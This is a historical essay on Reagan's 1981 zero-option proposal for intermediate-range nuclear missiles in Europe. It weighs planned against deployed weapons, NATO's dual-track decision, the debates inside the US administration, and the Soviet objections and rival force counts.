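# Reagan's 1981 zero option and offers to trade planned weapons for deployed ones

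## Deployed weapons, planned weapons and the missiles in Europe

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the 572 nuclear missiles that the United States planned to station in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped about 600 that it had already deployed. The two countries negotiated over the offer, which soon became known as the zero option, but Soviet leaders rejected it as one-sided. In 1987, however, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated more than twice as many of its own missiles as American ones.

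A deployed system is a weapon or capability that is in use or ready for use, while a planned system is one that a government has designed, tested or announced but not yet put in place. Trading one for the other is awkward even when each side gives up the same number.

The most obvious difference between planned and deployed missiles is money. The owner of a planned missile has paid only for a design and perhaps some tests, and keeps the rest of the budget if the plan is cancelled. In late 1979 the White House had not yet asked Congress for the money to produce the missiles it meant for Europe, and its representative David Aaron told the allies that it could not ask until they agreed to deploy them. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) describes that exchange from declassified American records. An owner who scraps a missile already paid for loses years of use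 that would have cost little more. Strictly speaking, the owner should weigh that loss rather than the money already spent.

Planned missiles are also sometimes never deployed, so a government that trades them away may be giving up something it would never have had. When NATO approved the 572 missiles, the Dutch government postponed its own decision for two years and the Belgian government for six months, so nobody could say how many would be deployed. The technology was also unfinished. In *Test and Evaluation of Land-Mobile Missile Systems*, an insider's history of the American test programme, Mentzer dates the first successful test flight of one of the two new missiles to January 1983, more than a year after Reagan's offer, though his dates need some care because he puts the NATO decision two months too early.

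Deployed weapons are also easier for the other side to observe than planned ones. American intelligence kept finding new Soviet missile bases through the autumn of 1979, although Aaron warned the allies that a more dispersed layout was making the missiles harder to track. The new American missiles were still only planned, so Soviet planners had no bases to photograph. They had two figures for the range of the new ballistic missile, an official 1,800 kilometres and an early manufacturer's claim of 2,500, and the distance to Moscow fell between them.

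A country that cancels a planned weapon can reverse its decision more easily than one that scraps deployed missiles. It still has the drawings and the engineers, and it can redo much of the work before anyone notices. A country that has scrapped its missiles can also rebuild them, but it has to pay for them again and redeploy them where the other side is watching.

Whether a particular trade is fair still depends on the missiles, since a planned weapon may be much better than the old one it would be traded for.

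### The missiles

Negotiators came to call these weapons intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF. They were land-based missiles that could cross much of Europe but not the Atlantic. The 1987 treaty covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021, *The INF Treaty of 1987*) and excluded any launched from aircraft or ships. NATO documents of the 1970s use the term "long-range theatre nuclear forces" for the longer-range part of this group.

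The new Soviet weapon was the SS-20, which entered service in 1976. It travelled by road on its launcher, and the standard version carried three warheads that could strike separate targets. The Soviet Union also had two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5, with one large warhead each. The American weapons were the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that would replace the shorter-range Pershing 1a in West Germany, and the ground-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless jet adapted from the Navy's Tomahawk.

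| Missile | Range | Warheads | Status in late 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-4 | about 1,900 km | one, 1 megaton | deployed since 1959 |
| SS-5 | about 4,000 km | one, about 1 megaton | deployed |
| SS-20 | about 4,800 km | three, 150 kilotons each | deployed since 1976 |
| Pershing II | 1,700–1,800 km | one, 5–80 kilotons | planned for 1983 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 2,500 km | one, variable yield | planned for 1983 |

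The Soviet ranges come from Time magazine in November 1981, converted from miles. The American ranges come from Mentzer and from *Pershing 2*, an entry in the missile database of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Soviet officers who later talked about the SS-20 gave different accounts of its purpose. Burr cites a missile tester who saw it as a replacement for obsolete rockets and a chance to build a mobile missile from one stage of an existing intercontinental missile. A general claimed that it let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage", which Burr considers an exaggeration made in hindsight. The general also admitted that he and his colleagues had not foreseen some consequences of deploying it.

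The two arsenals differed more in accuracy than in range. Accuracy is usually measured by the radius within which half the warheads fall. Time gave 100 yards for the SS-20, but the Federation of American Scientists gives 550 metres, and 450 for the version that the Soviet army deployed in December 1980. The Federation's figures come from a technical history and deserve more trust than a news magazine's. CSIS gives 30 metres for the Pershing II. As its warhead came down, a radar in the nose scanned the ground, and the guidance system compared the returns with a stored map of the target area and corrected the warhead's path. The cruise missile was also very accurate, and according to Time it was more accurate than the Pershing II. It followed the terrain at low height and gave only a faint radar echo, but it flew far more slowly than a ballistic missile.

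The Pershing II's flight time was disputed. The Soviet government and the Western peace movements put the time from launch to impact at 5 to 8 minutes, while NATO's military experts calculated 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues attribute the gap to the time Warsaw Pact reconnaissance needed to confirm a launch, which West German diplomats realised in 1983 was about ten minutes. Subtracting ten minutes from NATO's figure leaves 5 to 10, which is close to the Soviet one. The two figures are therefore roughly consistent if the Soviet one means warning time, although Soviet spokesmen did not present it that way. The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) is consistent with this reading. In it, the head of the agency's arms control staff wrote that Soviet border sites would first detect the missile some 8 to 10 minutes before impact, and that so short a warning was "essentially useless".

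He also thought that Soviet complaints about range and flight time were partly a cover for worry about accuracy. A Pershing II could destroy buried command centres, missile silos and warhead stores, which its predecessor could not. This is one analyst's reading of Soviet motives, but it is consistent with the missile's capabilities. Geography added to the worry, because the older Pershing reached only 740 kilometres, short of Soviet territory, and a Soviet planner could imagine a nuclear war in Central Europe that stopped at the Soviet border. He could no longer imagine this once the new missiles were in place. The Soviet missiles threatened America's allies and its troops in Europe, but no part of the United States except Alaska and the Aleutian Islands.

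### The dual-track decision

The push for new missiles in Europe came more from West Germany than from Washington. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, drew attention to the subject in October 1977 with a speech about "disparities between East and West", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In an interview two years later, quoted in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, he asked for "a sufficient counterweight" rather than a one-for-one match of the Soviet missiles.

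The West German diplomat Klaus Blech explained the reasoning to American officials in October 1978. If both sides were firing weapons of European range in a nuclear war in Europe, NATO would run out first because it had fewer. The American president would then have to either stop or fire intercontinental missiles, which would invite an attack on American cities, and he would face that choice well before Soviet leaders faced anything similar. If Soviet leaders expected him to stop, the American guarantee to Europe would lose much of its force even in peacetime. NATO officials called this danger "decoupling".

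British diplomats thought that the West Germans had "overreacted". When an American official told Blech's delegation that only perceptions had changed, the delegation replied that "reality was changed". The Carter administration came round largely for the sake of the alliance. An interagency study in the summer of 1978 set out four options: reinforcing the existing posture, deploying new missiles, pursuing arms control, or combining new missiles with arms control. The study judged that keeping to the existing posture would be a "completely inadequate" answer to German concerns, that missiles alone might set off a general downturn in relations with Moscow, and that combining missiles with arms control had the fewest drawbacks.

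West European governments had their own reasons to want talks as well as missiles. State Department officials noted in August 1978 that the West German government needed arms control as "cover" at home for accepting new nuclear weapons. That government also refused to be the only one to host them because it feared "political and strategic isolation", and Blech complained that his country had to be strong enough to beat the Russians but weaker than Luxembourg. Norwegian, Danish and Dutch diplomats were even more reluctant. Norway's ambassador warned that new missiles should not hinder a negotiated settlement, and anti-nuclear campaigners were putting heavy pressure on the Dutch government.

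The result was the dual-track decision of 12 December 1979. NATO (1979) announced that it would station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, each with a single warhead, while the United States offered Moscow negotiations on such missiles. The alliance would also withdraw 1,000 older American warheads, so the total in Europe would fall. Any limits had to be verifiable and equal for both sides.

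NATO chose 572 missiles as a compromise between two worries. Its planners thought a token force would impress nobody, but they deliberately stayed far below the 3,900 warheads they expected the Soviets to have by the mid-1980s. A force that matched the Soviet one might suggest that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe without using America's intercontinental missiles, and the decision was meant to dispel that idea.

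The first missiles were due in 1983. The next day in the House of Lords, Lord Shinwell asked whether building work would start before a definite decision to deploy (Hansard, 1979). The defence minister answered that facilities would obviously be needed before the missiles arrived. A planned system becomes a deployed one gradually, and its owner has more to lose each year from cancelling it.

### Chips, freezes and linkage

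A bargaining chip is a planned or existing system that its owner values at least partly for what it can be traded for in negotiation. The allies never quite settled whether the 572 missiles were bargaining chips. Their experts had written in September 1979 that arms control must be "a complement to, not a substitute for" the new missiles, and that the missiles were needed in their own right. But the ministers ended their communiqué with a promise to re-examine NATO's requirements in light of what negotiation achieved. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* treats this as a paradox: governments declared the missiles necessary but lacked the political will to rule out trading them. Part of the explanation must be that governments were addressing both military planners, who needed a reason to build the missiles, and voters in the host countries, who needed a reason to hope they would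 never arrive.

In November 1978 the State Department cautioned that, with the missiles as bargaining chips, NATO's position would at first rest on "programs that had not reached fruition". Britain's representative concluded that the earlier the talks began, "the weaker our hand might be". Dutch diplomats suggested approving production now and deciding on deployment after seeing what the talks brought, which would keep the bargaining chip without committing NATO to deploy the missiles. Aaron called separating the two decisions "artificial and simply not feasible".

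A freeze is an agreement or pledge to add nothing new while keeping what is already in place, and a moratorium is a freeze that a government declares without a treaty. A freeze favours the side that has already built its weapons. In August 1979 Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst, predicted that Moscow might open with a freeze on missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 kilometres, which would have left every SS-20 in place and kept every Pershing II and cruise missile out of Europe. In November, Denmark's representative proposed that NATO postpone its decision by six months and demand an immediate Soviet freeze on the SS-20 and the new Backfire bomber. No other ally supported him.

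Two years before Reagan proposed the zero option, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to trade deployed weapons for planned ones. On 6 October 1979 he proposed to reduce the medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO stationed no new missiles, which would have left Moscow with missiles of this class and NATO with none. He gave no figure for the reduction and did not say whether new SS-20s would keep arriving, and Burr regards the offer as a non-starter partly for that reason.

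Linkage means making agreement on one class of weapons depend on agreement about another. In the best-known example from this period, Moscow tied a deal on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) to limits on American missile defence in 1986, according to the State Department history *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*. NATO had taken a similar approach in 1979 when it placed the missile talks inside SALT III, a planned further round of negotiations on intercontinental weapons, although American officials feared that the extra subject would "overburden" those negotiations.

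NATO's terms called for equal ceilings but gave no number. Five weeks before the ministers met, the Dutch representative had asked his colleagues to state in writing that arms control might succeed so completely that NATO could suspend its own missile plans. He called this a theoretical "zero deployment" option. The others agreed to include the wording, provided that it appeared in "appropriate balance".

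## The American offer of November 1981

Zero became the American position two years after the Dutch suggestion. On 18 November 1981 Reagan told the National Press Club in Washington that the United States would cancel the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. American negotiators would present the proposal at talks due to open in Geneva on 30 November. Reagan also promised to negotiate in good faith and to consider Soviet proposals, according to the text in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013).

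### The terms and the arithmetic

Reagan gave his figures in warheads. Over six years, he said, the Soviet Union had deployed 750 of them on mobile ballistic missiles, and it now had 1,100 on its three types of missile together. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so 750 warheads means 250 missiles. The other 350 warheads sat on older missiles with one warhead each. The number of SS-20s agrees with the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a memorandum that the head of the agency's arms control staff wrote eight days before the speech. He counted 252 launchers. (TNF stands for theatre nuclear forces, the older name for INF.)

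| Missile | Number | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 (deployed) | about 250 | 3 | about 750 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 (deployed) | about 350 | 1 | about 350 |
| Soviet total | about 600 | | about 1,100 |
| Pershing II (planned) | 108 | 1 | 108 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile (planned) | 464 | 1 | 464 |
| American total | 572 | | 572 |

The two sides would have given up nearly equal numbers of missiles, but the Soviet Union would have given up almost two warheads for every one that the United States cancelled. All of the Soviet warheads were already deployed, while the American ones were still only planned. More than half of the Soviet missiles, however, were of the two older types.

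Some later accounts confuse missiles with warheads. The historian Lawrence Wittner wrote in Boston Review that Moscow was to give up "its 1,100 missiles", nearly double the real number.

The Soviet total was still rising. Reagan said that a new SS-20 entered service every week, and the CIA expected another 81 launchers, with 243 warheads, at bases then under construction. The zero option would have cancelled planned missiles on both sides, but only the Soviet Union would have had to scrap deployed ones.

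Reagan's offer named types of missile and set no geographical limit, so it also covered SS-20s in Soviet Asia. The NZPA-Reuter report *U.S. to propose big N-arms cut in Europe* had led readers to expect an offer about missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the Congressional Research Service (1982), which writes briefings for Congress, described the offer in much the same way a year later.

According to the CIA memorandum, the American agencies had already agreed that the first phase of talks would cover only land-based missiles. It would exclude all sea-based weapons and the forces of third countries, which in practice meant Britain and France. American negotiators would discuss aircraft only to rebut Soviet claims about the balance. The agencies also agreed that satellites and other remote monitoring alone could not verify a deal, but they left the details of inspection for later.

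Reagan claimed that the Soviet Union had a superiority of about six to one in intermediate-range forces. Time's *A New Numbers Game* objected that he had left out NATO weapons and American nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines stationed within reach of the Soviet Union. It cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which put the Soviet advantage closer to three to one.

### From Bonn to the Pentagon

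The West German government had lobbied for a zero option throughout 1981, as Geiger shows in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*. Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, led a coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats, and the peace movement had many supporters in both parties. The two men threatened to resign if their parties abandoned the dual-track decision, but also held out hope that talks might make the missiles unnecessary. Genscher took the idea to the British, French and Italian foreign ministers in July and to Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, in September. The night before Reagan's speech, Schmidt said on television that the Americans had adopted the proposal "after long talks with us".

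The idea may also have come from the peace movement. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a British campaigner against the missiles, on the evening of the speech. He told her with a chuckle that the administration had taken the zero option from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". His joke is weak evidence of the policy's origin, and Geiger found that many West German activists opposed the zero option because they expected Moscow to reject it and feared that the talks would then stall at once.

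The movement's pressure on governments is much better documented. Early in 1981 the Reagan administration was in no hurry to negotiate. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, and his aides spoke of European "blackmail", and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, complained of "moaning and groaning". Haig wanted talks soon because he thought the allies would not accept the missiles without them. In May, after a visit from Schmidt, Reagan committed to giving both halves of the dual-track decision equal weight. The Congressional Research Service thought the anti-nuclear movements in Europe and the United States had played a significant part in moving the administration from study to negotiation.

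The idea's main advocate inside the administration was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and an opponent of arms control who had fought the SALT agreements as a Senate aide. He adopted the European idea and, according to Time, extended it to every SS-20 in the Soviet Union, reasoning that a mobile missile aimed at China could be driven to where it threatened Europe. Weinberger then argued for it at the White House.

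Geiger calls the supporters of the zero option a "weird coalition". Schmidt's government wanted a proposal that might succeed and would calm its voters in the meantime. State Department officials who favoured arms control feared that zero would deadlock the talks, and in Geiger's account Weinberger and Perle supported it for that reason.

The British government had a more basic objection. Michael Quinlan, the senior policy official at the Ministry of Defence, thought that NATO needed the new missiles whatever the Soviet Union did. His reasoning, as Barton sets it out in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, was that NATO's strategy depended on having a response ready at every level between battlefield nuclear weapons and all-out war. The bombers that covered the middle of that range were ageing and might not get through Soviet air defences, and scrapping SS-20s would not fix this.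 Schmidt, by contrast, saw the missiles as an answer to a Soviet advantage, so if the Soviet missiles went, NATO could do without its own. Barton concludes that Schmidt's analysis allowed for a zero option and Quinlan's did not.

Schmidt considered cancelling the planned Pershing II a fair exchange for removing the threat it was meant to answer, while Quinlan thought cancelling it would leave a gap in NATO's defences. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, nevertheless told Parliament on 3 December 1981 that she warmly welcomed the offer (Hansard 1981). Barton attributes her support partly to Britain's need for American help in keeping its own nuclear force out of the talks. Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that she had gone along with the zero option "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept".

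### The choice before the National Security Council

Reagan discussed the proposal with a smaller planning group on 5 November and with the full National Security Council on 12 November. For the first meeting, Allen circulated an unsigned paper with his memorandum *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1981). The paper draws on Pentagon studies and presents the Defense Department's case, so it probably came from that department.

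Its author thought the American position weak, because opponents were attacking the missile plans in all five countries due to host them. He regarded the Dutch postponement as effectively a cancellation. The Belgian government seemed ready to proceed but would not announce that it was taking part. Schmidt was under extreme pressure from his own party, and the Italian programme had technical problems. Only Britain was reliably going ahead, and a change of government could end the programme there too.

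The United States had to negotiate, because otherwise the allies would refuse the missiles. But a modest agreement might be just as damaging. The author imagined a "generous" Soviet offer to cut 250 SS-20s to 150 while NATO deployed nothing. Allied governments would be tempted to accept and drop their plans to deploy missiles. He thought this would probably be worse than leaving all 250 with no NATO missiles, because the allies would have accepted the imbalance and lost the will to correct it. Even 150 SS-20s might be enough for Soviet purposes. According to the paper, the Soviet Union already had far more weapons of this kind than it needed to hit every important target in Western Europe, and only a cut to nearly zero would reduce the threat much.

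A demand for zero avoided that trap. If the Soviet Union refused, the public would blame Moscow for the deadlock, and NATO could go ahead with its missiles. The author wrote that a long stalemate seemed "the condition most conducive to progress on modernization". If the Soviet Union accepted, it would give up its SS-20s. Zero would also be easier to verify than any other number, because a launcher can fire again if its crew has spare missiles. Only with a limit of zero would finding a single missile prove a violation.

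The paper also argued that Moscow would not trade deployed missiles for "paper airplanes", and would trade them for planned missiles only if Soviet leaders feared that the new missiles would arrive. On this view, the offer could work only if the allies kept preparing to deploy the missiles that the United States was offering to cancel.

Reagan seems to have decided at the first meeting. His *Diary Entry* (1981) for 5 November records a plan to announce on television, just before Brezhnev's visit to West Germany, that the United States would ask for "total elimination of Theatre Nuclear weapons in Europe". A week later he described the council meeting in one line, as a session on "particulars" for the start of the talks.

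The CIA memorandum describes two of those details that were still in dispute. Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to propose only zero. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to propose the lowest equal level that both sides could agree on, preferably zero. Under their version, American negotiators could say from the start that they would consider equal ceilings of up to 572. Time describes the State Department's aim as equality in warheads. A ceiling of 572 warheads would have let the Soviet Union keep about 190 SS-20s and the United States deploy everything it planned.

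The main argument for a flexible ceiling was that Moscow might accept it. The unsigned paper had already argued against one, on the grounds that the allies would probably not deploy even a reduced number of missiles once an agreement existed. A treaty with equal limits could therefore leave the Soviet Union with missiles and NATO with none.

The other dispute was over the SS-12/22, a shorter-range Soviet missile with about 120 launchers. Weinberger wanted the Soviet Union to scrap it along with the SS-20. The other agency heads, including the Joint Chiefs, preferred to limit it separately. The CIA's arms control chief sided with them. He thought the missile was not in the same class as the SS-20 and that including it would make the proposal look unserious to the allies. He advised the director to support zero only, without the SS-12/22, and to call this the "credible" zero option. Reagan's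 speech matched this recommendation.

### Whether the offer was meant to be refused

The author of the CIA memorandum reported a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was "both negotiable with the Soviets and in the U.S. national security interest". The council's own briefing paper left this out. On this view, the political aims of the talks came first. The United States should secure allied governments' support for the missiles and persuade Western publics that Soviet intransigence was preventing a worthwhile agreement.

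This was one official's account of what others thought, but he wrote it at the time, for his own director and not for the public. It shows that officials expected the talks to fail, but not that they would have been sorry to see zero accepted. The same official wrote that a Soviet acceptance would leave the United States better off militarily than it was then, or than it had been before the first SS-20. So he thought zero was in the American interest and the obstacle was that Moscow would not agree.

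Haig thought so too, but drew the opposite conclusion. According to Wittner, he objected that the zero option was "not negotiable" and would make people suspect a "frivolous propaganda exercise", or a cover for building more weapons. Haig wanted the missiles deployed as much as Weinberger did, but he worried that an offer nobody took seriously would fail to win over the Europeans. The unsigned paper replied that "credible" in this argument only meant "negotiable", and that any terms close to what Moscow would readily accept would be bad for the United States.

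Several officials later said the offer was designed to fail. Thomas Graham of the arms control agency called it "a formula for stalemate" and said its real purpose was to make sure the deployments went ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew at first hand that some of its designers believed it would not be accepted. The presidential directive that set out the policy gave American negotiators no fallback position, which fits this account. But Graham's agency had lost the argument over the proposal, which may have biased his memory. MacEachin spoke only of "some of the people", and Wittner notes in Boston Review that other officials denied the charge.

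Perle recalled that Weinberger, his superior, hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", and the United States would then lose its missiles. Weinberger came round once he concluded that the offer would eventually lead to deployment. Perle had less reason to fear Soviet acceptance. According to the CIA memorandum, he expected the allies to refuse the missiles in the end, saw little military sense in the programme, and preferred other weapons, such as sea-launched cruise missiles. The proposal did not limit those weapons. If Perle was right about the allies, Soviet acceptance would have removed deployed Soviet missiles in return for the cancellation of American missiles that could never have been deployed.

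Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation in Geneva, defended the zero option as a starting point. He told Time that the United States needed a "going-in position" that was concise enough for one paragraph of a speech and would make an impression at home and abroad. Negotiators usually expect to move from their opening position, so Nitze could expect Moscow to reject zero without wanting the talks to fail. His readiness to look for a compromise in 1982 suggests that he did see zero as a starting point.

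Reagan is harder to place among these views. Time described him as a president who paid little attention to arms control and disliked its complexity, but liked the boldness of zero and thought the Soviet Union should be penalized for having moved ahead. In his memoirs he traced the proposal to "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe" and the protests there, and he remembered Weinberger's argument that it would put Moscow on the defensive, so he knew about its propaganda value. But on the day of the speech he wrote in his diary that he had asked the Soviet Union to "join us in total elimination" of medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe, and that he had been "talking peace" in a bulletproof vest. Neither this entry nor the one of 5 November contains any hint that he hoped for a refusal.

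Historians who think Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons rely mostly on what he did later. Wittner points to a speech of January 1984 in which Reagan supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms", against the advice of officials who thought the idea too radical. That September, Reagan took the Soviet foreign minister aside and told him he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Barton writes that Reagan saw the 1987 treaty as a step towards that goal. These statements are good evidence for what Reagan believed in the mid-1980s but weaker evidence for 1981, when, as Wittner says, anticommunism and a hawkish military policy offset his qualms about nuclear weapons.

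The treaty cannot settle the question either, because an official writing in 1981 could have expected, or hoped for, a refusal even though the Soviets later accepted. The Air & Space Forces Association's introduction to the speech treats that acceptance as proof that critics were wrong to dismiss the offer as unrealistic propaganda, but it shows only that they were wrong about what could eventually be negotiated.

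On balance, most of Reagan's officials expected Moscow to refuse and planned to use the refusal to get the missiles into Europe. There is much less evidence that they would have regretted Soviet acceptance, and it is strongest for Weinberger early in the debate. Reagan himself probably meant the offer, but he also adopted it on the advice of people who valued it for other reasons. He did not have to choose between their reasons and his own as long as the Soviet Union refused. Wittner thinks the administration would have struggled to abandon its own proposal if a Soviet leader ever accepted it.

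## The Soviet objection and the counter-offers, 1981–1983

The American ambassador had given the Soviet government the details of Reagan's speech in advance, and TASS, the official Soviet news agency, dismissed the offer almost at once as "a mere propaganda ploy, designed to stalemate the Geneva talks". According to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call*, TASS complained that Reagan wanted to eliminate the Soviet Union's existing defences in Europe while leaving American aircraft and submarines and the British and French nuclear forces in place. It also called his claim of a six-to-one Soviet advantage "absolutely fantastic".

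Brezhnev travelled to Bonn a few days later with much the same offer as in 1979. If NATO dropped its plans, the Soviet Union would "reduce the total" of its missiles, though *Time* noted that he did not say by how much. In February 1982 he wrote to Willy Brandt, the chairman of West Germany's Social Democrats, to complain about the talks. He called the zero option "a mockery of reason" and said it would amount to unilateral Soviet disarmament. He added that Brandt had agreed, when they last met, that nobody could demand this of the Soviet Union. The letter appears in the Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009), a collection of documents from several countries' archives.

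Yuri Andropov succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982 and took the same position that month. "Let no one expect unilateral disarmament from us," he said. "We are not naive people."

Soviet leaders made three logically independent objections to the zero option. First, they said the Soviet Union would have to scrap real missiles in return for missiles that did not exist. Second, they said the Americans had left out other Western forces that could strike Soviet territory. Third, they said the two sides already had equal forces, so an unequal cut would upset the balance.

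### Real missiles for missiles on paper

Brezhnev told Brandt that NATO would not have to destroy a single missile or aircraft under Reagan's offer. This was true, since Reagan had offered only to cancel missiles that were still being tested.

But by mid-1982 the American missiles were more than plans. Gellner (1982), in *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had ordered Pershing II production to begin before testing was complete in order to meet the December 1983 deployment date. The Army had ordered more than the 108 missiles meant for West Germany, partly for testing. Workers were preparing sites in Britain and Italy, and the Air Force expected the cruise missiles on schedule.

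There were also good reasons to doubt that the missiles would ever arrive. The Pershing II programme had fallen behind schedule, and Gellner was unsure it would be ready on time. Early in 1983 the journalist Strobe Talbott, in *Playing Nuclear Poker*, wrote that the missiles were "not only undeployed—they may be undeployable". He mentioned trouble on the test ranges and in Congress, but considered opposition in Europe far more serious. Women had set up a permanent protest camp at Greenham Common, the British base due to receive the first cruise missiles, and the Labour Party opposed the deployment. The Belgian and Dutch governments had attached so many conditions that nobody could predict what they would do. The West German government was keeping its Pershing II sites secret to head off protests, and faced an election in March 1983. Talbott thought that if Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor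 as chancellor, lost that election or changed his mind, the other host countries would almost certainly back out too.

A Soviet planner therefore had reason to discount the American promise but not to dismiss it, and Soviet leaders did not dismiss it. Paul Warnke, a former director of the American arms control agency, pointed out that they had worked hard to get limits on ground-launched cruise missiles into the SALT II treaty of 1979, years before any were ready. Brezhnev had also been offering since 1979 to remove some deployed missiles if NATO cancelled its planned ones. In the minutes of a Politburo meeting on 31 May 1983, which the Wilson Center also reprints, Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said that many Western countries were ready for deployment, and Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, acknowledged that the missiles might well be deployed. They were speaking in private, so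 their remarks are better evidence of what they expected than anything they told the press.

Soviet leaders had not always refused to give up more deployed weapons than the other side. In November 1981, Brezhnev told *Der Spiegel* that the Soviet Union had accepted larger reductions than the United States in SALT II so that both could reach parity. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's arms control director, defended the zero option in similar terms, as "unequal reductions to achieve equal results". He conceded that Moscow would not accept it on the nuclear numbers alone, but hoped that Soviet leaders would want a more stable relationship with the West.

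According to Talbott, the Soviet Union had agreed in the SALT talks to dismantle only small numbers of its most outdated weapons, and had done even that reluctantly. The SS-20, by contrast, was new, and the Soviet government had spent billions of roubles developing it and training its crews.

### The forces that the offer left out

When Brezhnev met Brandt in June 1981, he asked for talks that would include British and French forces as well as American "forward-based systems", meaning nuclear-armed aircraft stationed within reach of the Soviet Union. He wanted British and French weapons counted on the Western side when negotiators worked out the final balance, but he did not insist that either country reduce them.

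The United States refused, and its officials said they could not bargain over other countries' weapons. Rostow told Congress that the United States would neither include the British and French forces nor compensate the Soviet Union for them. The British and French governments also classed their weapons as strategic, unlike the SS-20. American officials wanted to leave aircraft for later because counting them was so hard.

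Washington could reasonably say that it had no authority to give up British or French missiles, but a British Polaris missile could still destroy a Soviet city. Gellner noted that Britain and France aimed their weapons at the Soviet Union, were allied with the United States and planned to add warheads. He concluded that any lasting agreement would have to account for their forces somewhere. Even François Mitterrand, the French president, privately accepted part of the Soviet argument. According to a note of his conversation with Brandt in September 1981, he considered it legitimate for the Soviet Union to have a counterbalance to the French force, although he would not allow anyone to negotiate about that force.

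Soviet negotiators had pressed to include the same forces in the SALT talks but eventually signed an agreement that left them out. Gellner did not expect the Soviets to keep making that concession while both forces grew.

American officials were also inconsistent about weapons that could move. They wanted to count SS-20s in Soviet Asia because the missiles were mobile. Gellner observed that, by the same reasoning, the Soviet Union could ask to count the planes on every American aircraft carrier and American fighter-bombers based in the United States, which routinely flew to Europe by refuelling in the air.

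Brezhnev called the demand about Asia "absurd". About 100 SS-20s were reportedly aimed at China, and another 100 in western Siberia could be aimed at either China or Europe. China had a hundred or more missiles of its own, some able to reach Soviet territory, and would have given up none. Gellner thought it unreasonable to expect Moscow to accept these terms. The Americans also had reason to worry, because a treaty that covered only Europe would have let the Soviet Union move its missiles east and bring them back in a crisis.

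### Whether the two sides were already equal

Soviet officials claimed that NATO had 986 medium-range systems in or around Europe and the Soviet Union had 975. The State Department published its own count of 560 U.S. systems and 3,825 Soviet ones to support Reagan's figure of six to one. Gellner set out both counts item by item.

| Weapons | Soviet count | State Department count |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft | 555 | 560 |
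| American and West German Pershing 1 missiles | 180 | not counted |
| British and French missiles | 162 | not counted |
| British and French bombers | 91 | not counted |
| Western total | 986 | 560 |
| SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 missiles | 496 | 600 |
| SS-12 and SS-22 missiles | not counted | 100 |
| Soviet submarine missiles | 18 | 30 |
| Soviet medium-range bombers | 461 | 395 |
| Soviet fighter-bombers | not counted | 2,700 |
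| Soviet total | 975 | 3,825 |

(The Western items in the Soviet count add up to 988, two more than the official total.)

The two governments agreed almost exactly on the number of American aircraft. Most of their disagreement came from the 2,700 Soviet fighter-bombers. If the State Department had left these out, its Soviet total would have been 1,125, and Reagan's six-to-one ratio would have been two to one. Adding the British and French forces to the Western side would have lowered it to about 1.4 to one.

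The Soviet count was at least as selective. The Soviet Union defined a medium-range weapon as one with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres, but included the Pershing 1, which fell well short of that. Gellner suggests that it was standing in for the Pershing II. The count also included the American F-4, a fighter-bomber, but left out 2,700 Soviet aircraft that the State Department considered comparable. Treating these aircraft alike would have put the Soviet Union ahead, by about 3.7 to one if the Soviet aircraft were added, or by about 1.35 to one if the 265 F-4s were removed from the American figures instead.

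The higher ratio is probably too high. Most of these aircraft could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and some aircraft of a given type could not carry nuclear bombs. The State Department seems to have counted every Soviet fighter-bomber of certain models but only some of the American aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons.

Talbott also objected that the Soviet method gave every system equal weight. An old British Vulcan bomber counted as much as a Backfire, one of the best bombers in the Soviet air force. A French land-based missile counted as much as an SS-20, which had three times as many warheads and almost twice the range.

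The State Department also asked how the balance could have stayed level since 1979 when the Soviet Union had added some 350 SS-20 warheads. Soviet officials replied that they had withdrawn old missiles as the new ones arrived, so both the number of missiles and their total explosive power had fallen. Gellner's figures support them on both points. The Soviet Union once had about 700 SS-4s and SS-5s, each with a one-megaton warhead. By late 1981 it had about 600 SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s, and their combined yield had fallen from 700 megatons to roughly 460. But the number of warheads had risen from 700 to about 1,100, and the new ones were more accurate.

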